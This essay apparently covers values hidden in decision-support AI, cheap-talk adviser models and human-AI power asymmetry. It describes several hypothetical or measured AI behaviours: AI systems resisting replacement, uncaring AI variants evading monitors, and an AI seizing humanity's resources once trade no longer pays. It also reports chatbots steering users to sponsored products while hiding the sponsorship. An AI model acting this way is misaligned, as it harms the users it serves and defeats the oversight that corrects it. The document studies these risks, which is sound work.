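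### Meaningful human control

A person can make the final choice without having much control over it. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2024) uses two conditions for meaningful human control from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does. If a loan officer approves every applicant who scores above a cutoff, and nobody at the bank or the software company can justify the cutoff, the system fails the tracing condition even though a person signs every loan.

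The two conditions can conflict. To track moral reasons, a system has to adapt when circumstances change, but if it adapts by itself, people may stop understanding it. This is a reason against letting a machine update its estimate of a patient's values without telling anyone.

Jonker and colleagues propose reflective hybrid intelligence, in which the person and the machine together examine the system's behaviour against a value that people have chosen. Neither can do this alone. People can't follow a fraud detector that analyses thousands of records a second, and they may lose concentration if moral questions seldom come up. The machine may not understand what a value means in a particular situation.

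The method combines a control loop from engineering with wide reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method associated with John Rawls. People using Rawls's method go back and forth between general principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories, and adjust them until they fit together. In the combined version, the work is divided roughly like this:

| Stage | The machine's part | The people's part |
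|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collect data, calculate indicators such as measures of fairness, flag anything unusual | Add what the machine can't observe, flag anything unusual |
| Analyse | Explain what it found and answer questions | Explain their own concerns and judge what the value requires here |
| Plan | Suggest changes, or point out missing expertise | Decide who else to involve and give final agreement to any change |

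They then carry out the change and monitor its effects, which may start another round. A log of the reasons for each decision lets people trace the decision later.

Jonker and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical negotiation assistant. Its user wants to negotiate fairly, so it offers her three principles: outcomes in proportion to what each party put in, comparable outcomes for both, or more for the party in greater need. She chooses need because the other negotiator is worse off. When he turns down a bid that clearly favours him, the assistant points out that he seems to be aiming for equal outcomes. She talks to him and realises that she has hurt his pride. She then adds a side job he could do for her, so that he can accept the larger share as earned.

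The assistant detected the pattern in the bids, but it had no information about the conversation or his pride. The division of labour is sensible, although a made-up case can't show that real users would reflect this carefully. The assistant still involves some value judgements. To monitor fairness it needs a formula, and the formula for equal outcomes depends on how the designers put the two parties' gains on a common scale. It is also supposed to raise an issue "in case of doubt", so someone has to decide how much doubt is enough.

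### The value judgement in an alert

Hospital alerts raise the same question. Suppose that a program estimates the probability p that a patient has a dangerous infection and can alert a doctor. If it alerts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. It should therefore alert when p is greater than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

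If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 10%. If a miss costs only 4, it is 20%. The difference matters for patients whose risk is in between, such as 100 patients who each have a 15% risk:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Total cost if it alerts for all 100 | Total cost if it alerts for none | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 85 | 135 | Alert |
| 4 | 20% | 85 | 60 | Don't alert |

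Two hospitals could agree that the risk is 15% and still need different thresholds, because they disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Whoever sets the threshold makes that choice, perhaps without noticing. A threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t) ÷ t times as bad as a false alarm. A programmer who leaves it at 50% because that looks neutral is treating a missed infection as no worse than an unnecessary check.

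Facts also affect the threshold. The formula assumes that an alert always prevents the harm. If treatment works only half the time, an alert saves an average of 4.5 instead of 9 for each infected patient, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. An auditor therefore can't tell what the designers valued from the threshold alone, and has to ask what they assumed about the treatment.

A defender of the fourth view might drop the alert and show every probability. That would work well in a consultation about A and B, where there are only four numbers to discuss. But a doctor responsible for 200 patients can't keep checking 200 numbers, so someone has to decide which to put at the top of the screen or show in red. A single threshold also can't suit every patient, because one may dread unnecessary tests while another would accept any number of them to avoid missing a cancer.

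### Choices made before the machine reports anything

Even the four risks in the treatment example depend on what the designers count as a serious side effect. Suppose another 10% of patients on B, and none on A, develop long-lasting fatigue. If fatigue counts, B's side-effect risk rises from 5% to 15%, and the switching weight rises from 0.4 to 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.67. The patient with a weight of 0.6 should now choose A, unless she thinks fatigue is much less bad than the other side effects. The designers' definition can therefore change her choice even though the medical evidence is the same and nobody has given her a recommendation.

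The training target can be just as important. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored its quality. A system that predicts only survival gives a patient no information about pain, however neutrally it displays its results. The period the prediction covers also matters, because an operation that is dangerous at first but helps in the long run can look bad after one year and good after five.

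McDougall, in *Computer knows best?* (2019), used Watson to argue that "fixed and covert" value judgements could bring back paternalistic medicine, with a computer in place of the doctor who knows best. But she thought systems like Watson could help doctors and patients decide together if designers made them "value-flexible", meaning that they respond to the individual patient's treatment goals.

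The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall had failed to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. He also thought she had overlooked how machine learning could use large amounts of data to personalise medicine. His distinction is a good defence of a system that reports the risks of A and B, but a weak defence of Watson, which ranks treatments and so needs a standard for what makes one better. Personalised predictions would give the patient more accurate estimates of her risks, but she would still have to decide how to weigh them.

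Language models make the distinction harder to maintain because they readily give recommendations as well as information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how these models handle ethical trade-offs than to their clinical accuracy and safety. Chandak and colleagues gave models clinical dilemmas that each had two reasonable options. When they removed the instruction to choose one and told the models only that they were experienced physicians advising a patient, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the options. The role probably encouraged this, so a prompt that asked only for the risks and considerations on each side would be a fairer test.

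The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values, with both sides counted equally, but the recommendations hardly varied between attempts. A patient could easily mistake such an explanation for neutral information.

Chandak and colleagues also estimated that four of the 12 models gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. When other physicians retagged the cases, most models' rankings of the values changed, but the comparison with physicians changed less, and three of the four models remained the furthest from the physicians.

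A model's recommendations also depend on assumptions about the patient's preferences when the patient hasn't stated any. In Basu's pilot experiment, GPT-5.2's recommendations without stated preferences averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This is weak evidence about these particular models, but it illustrates why leaving out the patient's values doesn't make a recommendation neutral.

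### How a difference in values limits information

Even if an adviser knows exactly the fact that the doctor needs and makes no recommendation, a difference in their values can prevent the fact from reaching her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed adviser who sends a message to a listener, who then decides what to do. Economists call this cheap talk because the adviser gives up nothing by sending the message and the listener can't verify it.

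In the simplest version, the severity of a patient's illness is a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The doctor wants the intensity of treatment to equal x. The adviser, perhaps a specialist whose clinic earns more from intensive treatment, wants it to equal x + b. The doctor knows b. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual intensity and the intensity they want.

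Exact reports don't work here. Suppose x is 0.50 and b is 0.05. If the doctor believes whatever she hears, the adviser will report 0.55. If she learns to subtract 0.05, he will report 0.60, and so on. Vague categories are more stable, because an adviser who wants to exaggerate has to move up a whole category and may end up with more treatment than even he wants.

The number of categories depends on b:

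1. The adviser divides the scale into N intervals and reports only which one contains x. The doctor chooses the midpoint of that interval, which is her best guess.
2. At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise he would misreport cases close to the boundary. He wants a treatment of boundary + b, so this point must be halfway between the two midpoints.
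3. Let the lower interval have length L and the upper one length U. Their midpoints are L/2 below the boundary and U/2 above it, so L/2 + b = U/2 − b. This gives U = L + 4b, which means that each interval is 4b longer than the one below.
4. If the first interval has length L, the lengths of all N add up to NL + 4b × (0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)), which equals NL + 2N(N − 1)b. They must fill the whole scale, so this total is 1.
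5. The first interval must have a positive length, so 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1.

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three distinguishable messages. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The adviser therefore sends the same message about every patient in the top half of the scale, from the moderately ill to the dying. Two messages are possible only if 4b is less than 1, so when b is 0.25 or more, nothing the adviser says can inform the doctor.

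The condition gives only the maximum that can be communicated, and the actual amount can be lower. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the messages are random and the listener ignores them. The choice of words doesn't matter either, so the adviser could use the names of football teams as long as both parties understood them. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

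The imprecision hurts both parties. With b = 0.05 and three messages, the doctor's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 with no information and zero with exact reports. The adviser's average loss is about 0.018. It would be 0.0025 if he could commit to reporting x exactly, but he has no way to do that in the model.

### Whether a machine is such an adviser

The model assumes that the adviser chooses messages to influence the doctor. A program trained to predict deaths and scored only on accuracy doesn't do this. Its figures can be exact and useful even if the hospital that bought it has different values from the doctor's. In effect, its training provides the commitment to honest reports that Crawford and Sobel's adviser lacks. I think this is the best argument for the fourth view, but it depends on the program being trained this way, which a promise to give "only information"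 doesn't guarantee.

The situation changes if the system learns from how people respond. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, give the example of a rental platform that suggests daily prices to hosts. They put a simple learning algorithm in the adviser's role and rewarded it according to what the listener did. When the two sides' interests differed, the algorithm never settled on Crawford and Sobel's intervals or any other stable way of communicating. In simulations, it sent the same message for all the high values and nearly exact messages for the low ones, but it kept inflating the messages for low values, so their meaning kept changing.

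Surprisingly, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. This result depends on the listener always knowing the algorithm's current policy. If the policy changes, a doctor who worked out last month what a score of 0.4 meant could misread it this month, and she would be unlikely to notice the change while treating patients.

Language models behave differently again, at least in a simple test. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the adviser's role and told them x, b and the payoffs. The models mostly reported x + b rather than vague categories, and at b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made little difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff.

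Some of the models could produce the strategic answer when told how many intervals to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on b, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Four models without extended reasoning never did. But the simulated listener had learned to decode each model's messages, so vagueness would only have lowered the models' payoffs. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness raised their payoffs.

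A listener can recover x from x + b only if she knows b. Crawford and Sobel assume that she does, but a doctor may have no idea that the hospital or the manufacturer has biased the system. If she believes it is neutral and it adds 0.05 to every report, she will treat every patient slightly too intensively. A small hidden bias can still do less damage on average than a known one. Her average loss here is only about 0.0025, compared with 0.016 when she knows about the bias and the system can send only three vague messages. The hidden bias is still worrying because all the errors go in the same direction and she has no reason to correct them.

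A hospital can compare predicted death rates with actual ones and so detect a constant exaggeration, although the model rules out this kind of check. The comparison would still miss selective reporting. If the machine tells the patient the risk of death for A and B but leaves out the side effect, she will probably choose the wrong treatment for herself even though both figures are accurate.

### Making values explicit and adjustable

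People who hold the fourth view can accept that values remain in the machine and ask designers to let users see and change them. An alert could show that it gives one missed infection the same weight as nine false alarms, and include a control for changing that ratio. The treatment program could show the switching weight, list what counts as a serious side effect and let the patient remove fatigue from the list. Liu and Xiao (2023), in *Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model*, go further by proposing a system that takes detailed categories of patient values as inputs. It combines clinical evidence with arguments from the medical literature about how each value affects the choice of therapy.

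Basu discusses "Values In the Model" labels for systems whose values nobody wrote down. A symposium on AI in healthcare proposed the labels by analogy with nutrition labels. They would disclose the leanings a system has before it receives any information about the patient. One label per model may not be enough, since GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 for aggressiveness on the heart case and 3.0 on the cancer case.

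Getting a language model to respond to an explicit value is harder than labelling the value. Basu tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Without them, four out of eight recommendations moved in the expected direction. This rose to five when the model had to score each treatment on several criteria, or when it had to state its default leaning before and after considering the patient's preferences. Making it list the patient's values first didn't help. None of the differences was statistically significant.

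A control on the screen that only adds a sentence to the prompt might therefore have little effect. It would be safer to let the language model explain the options and use a formula to weigh them. In the treatment example, changing w from 0.2 to 0.6 always changes the result from A to B, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The patient also needs a chance to ask questions, because a disclosed weight of 0.2 won't mean much to her until someone explains how it affects her choice. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes two models of the doctor's role that meet this need better than the informative one, though both take more of the doctor's time than reading out four risks. In the interpretative model the doctor helps the patient identify her values, and in the deliberative model they discuss them together.

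Designers can't provide a control for a value judgement they haven't noticed, and patients will tire of the controls if there are too many. Most settings will need a default, which will apply to everyone who doesn't change it. Access to the controls also matters. If the hospital's managers can adjust the alert threshold but doctors and patients can't, the value is explicit and adjustable, but the patient is still treated according to the hospital's choice.

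## The view that agreement cannot replace alignment when power or interests diverge

A hospital that lets its managers but not its patients adjust a program's settings has power over those patients, however clearly it labels the settings. On the fifth view, such an imbalance undermines any agreement. An agreement between unequal parties lasts only while the stronger one needs the weaker one, fears it, or cares what happens to it. Without need or fear, the agreement depends on whether the stronger party cares, which is a question of alignment.

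The most precise version of this argument is about humanity as a whole. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines the hope that people and very capable AI will stay on good terms because each benefits from the other, which biologists call mutualism. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may still have well-paid work even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate because people set its goals, and the economist Robin Hanson would rely on laws that all parties accept. If any of them is right, the relationship could stay good for people whatever the AI values.

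### When exchange can leave both sides better off

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. The model has two benchmarks. The no-interaction baseline is how well off each side would be without the other, which for humans means how well off they were before AI. The disagreement point is how well off each side would be if bargaining failed. It can be much worse for humans than the baseline, because by then they may be competing with the AI for land and energy.

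The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all. Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans, and would produce 100 units of whatever it pursues if it had all the resources and full human support:

1. If it keeps everything, human support ends and it produces 100 × θ.
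2. If it leaves humans a share x that is large enough to sustain their work, it produces 100 × (1 − x).
3. It therefore gains from the exchange only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never give up a share of 1 − θ or more.
4. Humans gain only if x is larger than the share that makes them as well off as they were before AI.

An exchange that leaves both sides above their baselines is therefore possible only if

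θ < 1 − the larger of (the share that sustains human work, the share that restores the human baseline)

The second share depends on how much more people can do with their resources once AI exists. In Mohseni's calculations, the human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held everything (x = 1) and s was 1. If AI raises s to 5, they reach the same payoff, about 0.63, with a fifth of the resources. If sustaining their work takes a share of 0.3, the larger of the two shares is 0.3 and independence has to stay below 0.7.

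| AI's independence | Output if it keeps everything | Share it would give up | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | less than 0.50 | Yes, if humans get at least 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 60 | less than 0.40 | Yes, if humans get at least 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 75 | less than 0.25 | No |
| 0.9 | 90 | less than 0.10 | No |

In the third row, a share of 0.22 would restore the human baseline but wouldn't keep people working, so the AI would get nothing in return. Capability alone doesn't change the condition, because an AI ten times as productive would compare 1,000 × (1 − x) with 1,000 × θ and reach the same answer.

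The condition shows that a good bargain exists, but not that the parties will reach it. Suppose that a share of 0.1 is enough to keep people working, and that failed bargaining would cut their payoff from 0.63 before AI to 0.32. An AI with all the bargaining power would then offer 0.1, which is worth about 0.39 to them, and they would accept. They would be worse off than before AI, even though nobody had fought or broken a promise and the AI still depended on them completely.

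Humans can also have leverage if they are able to damage the AI. When the AI is fully independent, the damage has to exceed the share of output that humans need, which is a fifth in the example. If people could destroy 30 units, that would be enough against an AI that produces 100, where the share is 20, but not against one that produces 1,000, where the share is 200.

### How much the AI would have to care

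Without leverage, humans stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents care by a weight α between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on the human payoff, with the remaining weight on its own goal. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, the weight has to exceed

κ ÷ (κ + m)

where κ is what the AI can produce with a unit of resources, and m is the rate at which humans benefit from additional resources at the share that restores their baseline. With s = 5, m is about 1.84. The required weight is then 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, but in any fixed units the requirement approaches 1 as κ grows and m stays the same.

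Mohseni calls that last condition the premise of insatiable goals, and it is an assumption. If human productivity also rises tenfold, m rises to 18.4 and the required weight stays at 0.84. An AI with a goal that it could fully achieve would also need less care. Mohseni also assumes that human leverage will decline as AI becomes more capable, because AI will depend less on people and bargain more effectively, and people will be able to do it less damage relative to its output and will have more to lose if bargaining fails. The theorems only show what follows if these things happen. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, AI might always depend on people.

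The worry has some historical support, since the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles. But an AI that no longer needs people may have no reason to bother them. Mohseni agrees that this holds for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have, but replies that an AI with insatiable goals would want people's resources too.

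Even an AI population that starts out caring about humans may not stay that way. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and a caring variant leaves 30% of its resources to humans. Monitors catch half of the uncaring variants and take half the resources of each one they catch. An uncaring variant then loses 25% on average, less than the 30% a caring variant gives up, so uncaring variants take over. Catching two-thirds of them would prevent this by raising their average loss to about 33%.

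### The case for trade and legal rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also expects advanced AI to have goals that people don't want, but is more hopeful about exchange. Under current law, the company that makes an AI system owns it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system has a reason to resist, because it couldn't achieve its goal if it were replaced. Each side does best by defeating the other first, whatever the other does, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the gangsters who can't set traps.

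Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. A contract in which people and AI promise not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce smaller deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each deal benefits both sides, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would work less well, because it helps one side only at the other's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable.

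Mohseni's main reply to the proposal is that it works only while the gains from trade are large enough. Suppose that seizing everything people own would be worth 50 to an AI, once, while trading with them is worth 5 a year. Over 20 years trade is worth 100, so the AI does better by keeping the peace. If the AI becomes more independent and the gains from trade fall to 1 a year, trade is worth only 20 over the same period, and the AI does better by seizing everything.

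Salib and Goldstein expect the useful period to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to people and concentrating on what it does best. Mohseni answers that comparative advantage shows only that human work adds something. In the example with θ = 0.9, people add a tenth of the AI's output but need three-tenths of the resources. The two sides are closer than they seem, because Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They also describe private law rights as a foundation for further regulation, not a complete solution.

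Laws would protect people if they still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage over it. But someone has to enforce those laws, and if the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

### Whether a machine can be party to an agreement

A critic of all these theories could object that a machine can't make an agreement. People accept terms because they get something in return, and they keep to them partly because they would lose something by breaking them. A program that recommends treatment A gains nothing if the patient accepts and loses nothing if the patient refuses. It has no disagreement point, so there is no gain to enter in the Nash product. On this view, a doctor who asks what she and the program would agree to is only predicting how a device behaves.

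To coordinate with an AI system, a doctor may only need to predict what it will do. Mohseni defines a population's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do, and makes no claim about what goes on inside an AI system. The same approach works for virtual bargaining. If the program follows the sensible convention, a doctor who sees a single flag on a list of three drugs can rely on that flag, whether or not the program has anything at stake.

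The reply is much weaker when interests conflict, because a party then keeps its word for fear of losing something. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already lets corporations make contracts, and their proposal doesn't require AI to be conscious. But a corporation owns assets that a court can take, which is part of why others can rely on its promises. The right to hold property would give an AI system something to lose as well. A hospital's treatment program owns nothing, so if it breaks the terms, the patient's claim is against the hospital or the manufacturer.

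Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion from the model. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party to the bargain is whoever controls it, and α stands for how much they care about everyone else.

### From humanity to a single patient

Much of the model doesn't apply to decision support. A program that ranks treatments doesn't compete with the patient for land, and insatiable goals and the threat of conflict have no obvious counterparts in a hospital. The difference between the baseline and the disagreement point does apply, with the hospital as the second party.

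The patient with a value weight of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.38 with treatment A and 0.33 with B. Before the hospital bought the program, a doctor talked to her and she got B. Now the program recommends A, and a patient who wants to discuss alternatives has to wait three months for an appointment. If waiting would give her an expected loss of 0.45, she will accept A because it is better than waiting. She will have agreed to the treatment, but she will be worse off than before. The system would still pass a test that compared A only with refusing treatment.

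The argument about leverage also applies to hybrid decision support. Mohseni proves that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group receives only what it would get without an agreement. One patient among thousands is in much the same position, since her leaving hardly affects the hospital. A patients' association or a regulator would have more influence because the hospital can't replace either.

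### What happens when a chatbot has a sponsor

The conflict is easiest to see when the deployer earns money from particular recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 23 language models acted as flight-booking assistants, and each had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The instructions told the model that the company earned commission on some airlines and suggested prioritising those airlines, but left the choice to the model.

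Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. In further tests, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time when the lender was a sponsor. The models rarely lied about facts, but they often left out the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended the sponsored flight least often of these four models, failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

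These results also limit the argument that predictable conduct is enough. Someone who has read the company's instructions may well be able to predict how the models behave, but the traveller hasn't read them.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) partly repeated the experiment with 12 models and tested ways for users to protect themselves. Asking first for a neutral comparison table, which took about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and to zero on the two OpenAI models. This suggests that the models had the relevant information and would use it properly when asked. But users have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and the deployer could change the model's instructions in response.

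Wu and colleagues measured what models recommend but not how people act on the recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five language models. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

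| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

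The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This is evidence against disclosure as a remedy, at least in this form. It also matters for Mohseni's result about monitors, which counts customers leaving as a sanction. If few customers notice the steering, few will leave because of it, and the company will probably keep the version of the chatbot that earns the most commission.

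The experiment is better evidence of influence than of harm. The experimenters picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% more of the participants in the persuasion groups gave theirs up.

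Chatbots don't change every decision, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet the donations did not differ. This fits the second row of the table, where a chatbot that wasn't instructed to persuade had little effect. Instructing a chatbot to promote something seems to matter more than the conversation itself.

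The deployer may have a hidden aim other than making a sale. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,035 people talked to assistants with various hidden incentives, including commercial influence, making users dependent, and getting them to reveal personal data. A bank could similarly design its system to keep applicants talking in order to learn more about their finances.

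### Medical advice and the separation of advertising

Patients are more vulnerable than people choosing a book, because they often can't tell even afterwards whether a treatment was the right one. Economists call such services credence goods. In the experimental markets in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), experts could use a language model to advise their clients. When experts could hide a self-interested objective they had given the model, clients were less likely to avoid its dishonest recommendations and were worse off on average.

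A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that a drug advertisement can affect AI models' medical recommendations even when nobody instructs them to favour the drug. According to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), researchers gave 12 models clinical cases from 33 scenarios, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it. In four cases, they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Only 30% of the responses mentioned the advertisement as a reason.

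The advertisements didn't increase recommendations for drugs without supporting evidence. This is reassuring about safety, but it means the advertisements influence choices between medically reasonable options, which depend on the patient's values. If the maker of treatment A advertised and the program then favoured A, a reviewer checking for medical errors would find none, and the patient with a weight of 0.6 would still get the wrong treatment.

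Nobody has shown that this is happening in real services. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review published the month before the drug study, found evidence from other fields that models favour their own providers. In code generation, for example, seven models showed such preferences and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had asked for. The review found only two relevant studies in consumer health, and neither showed systematic commercial steering.

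ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot with advertising, keeps ads separate from its answers. OpenAI began showing ads to some American users in February 2026 and had extended them to several other countries by August. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company states that ads don't influence answers, that it labels them and displays them separately, and that they can't appear near topics such as health. Wu and colleagues accept that the subtler distortions they studied can't currently occur in these ads, according to Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Their results are therefore a warning about what could happen if advertising moved into the answers.

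That separation is a business decision. *PILA* (2026) describes a method for working advertisements smoothly into an answer, and one of its examples adds a liver supplement to an explanation of a liver complaint in traditional Chinese medicine. There is also financial pressure to integrate advertisements into answers. Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой* reports on a study by researchers in Frankfurt and Vienna, in which companies earned $0.52 for each dollar they spent on ChatGPT advertisements, compared with $3.40 for Google search advertisements. The researchers think that integrating advertisements into the answers could increase revenue but would risk users' trust.

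Users have more reason to trust OpenAI's promise if breaking it would be expensive, and outsiders can help make it expensive by checking whether the company keeps it. The drug study suggests that developers test their systems with and without advertisements to see whether the answers change. A hospital could make this test a condition of purchase, since it has the most leverage before signing the contract, and repeat it after every update. If the hospital itself has the conflict of interest, a regulator or a patients' association would have to insist on the test instead.

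## Whether shared values and complementary strengths make joint decisions better

A hospital's program could have no hidden sponsors and use the patient's own value weight without improving anyone's decisions. TANGO predicts that joint decisions will be better because people and machines have different strengths. How much those strengths can help depends on how often the person and the machine disagree, and on whose choice is followed when they do.

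### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 100 patients have a dangerous infection. The doctor is wrong in 20 cases and the program in 15, including 8 cases where both are wrong:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 73 | 7 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 12 | 8 |

In a yes-or-no task, two parties who are both wrong give the same answer, so nothing alerts them to the mistake. If the doctor and the program never reconsider a shared answer, they get 73 cases right and 8 wrong, leaving the 19 cases on which they disagree. The program is right in 12 of those, so if the doctor always defers to it, the pair scores 85, the same as the program alone. To beat the program, the pair needs to settle at least 13 of the 19 correctly. Settling all 19 correctly would give the highest possible score, 92.

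Complementarity, where a pair does better than the better of its two members, requires the two to make different errors. If a doctor got 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a program got 15 of those same 20 wrong and no others, the two would disagree in only 5 cases. The program would be right in all 5, so the doctor could add nothing. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 3 cases, and the pair could in principle get about 97 right.

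The doctor also has to know who is right when. Let r be the proportion of disagreements in which she overrules the program when it is wrong, and s the proportion in which she overrules it when it is right. The pair's score is then

73 + 12(1 − s) + 7r = 85 + 7r − 12s

This is above 85 only if r is more than 12/7, or about 1.7, times s, where 12/7 is the odds that the program is right when they disagree. In those cases, she has to be more than 1.7 times as likely to overrule the program when it is wrong as when it is right. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, the pair scores 82.5, above her own 80 but below the program's 85. *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, a framework for interpreting such experiments, explains more generally how following and overriding advice affect accuracy.

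Real users may fall just short of the threshold. In one task, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) of about 41% and over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) of about 35%. If those rates held in the 19 disagreements, s would be 0.41 and r would be 0.65, and the pair would score just under 85.

By this arithmetic, the best program is one whose errors are as unlike the doctor's as possible. But *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) finds that programs with errors similar to people's can have other benefits, possibly because people recognise familiar mistakes more easily. If so, a designer who reduces the overlap in errors might also make it harder for the doctor to tell which answer is right.

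### What the experiments have found

The most useful starting point is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they repeated the exercise for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers:

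| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with the machine than without it, but on average the pair did worse than its better member alone. A doctor who overrules the program at random produces the same pattern. The newer figure of −0.35 shows that the problem persists despite generative AI. It doesn't show that the problem has grown, because the two estimates have overlapping margins of error, and removing outlying experiments changes the newer one to −0.20.

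The average combines very different results. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than their better member on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). The estimate for creation tasks, such as writing or making images, was positive (+0.19). It was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let people supply the ideas while the machine does the routine work. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision and then had to reconcile their answers.

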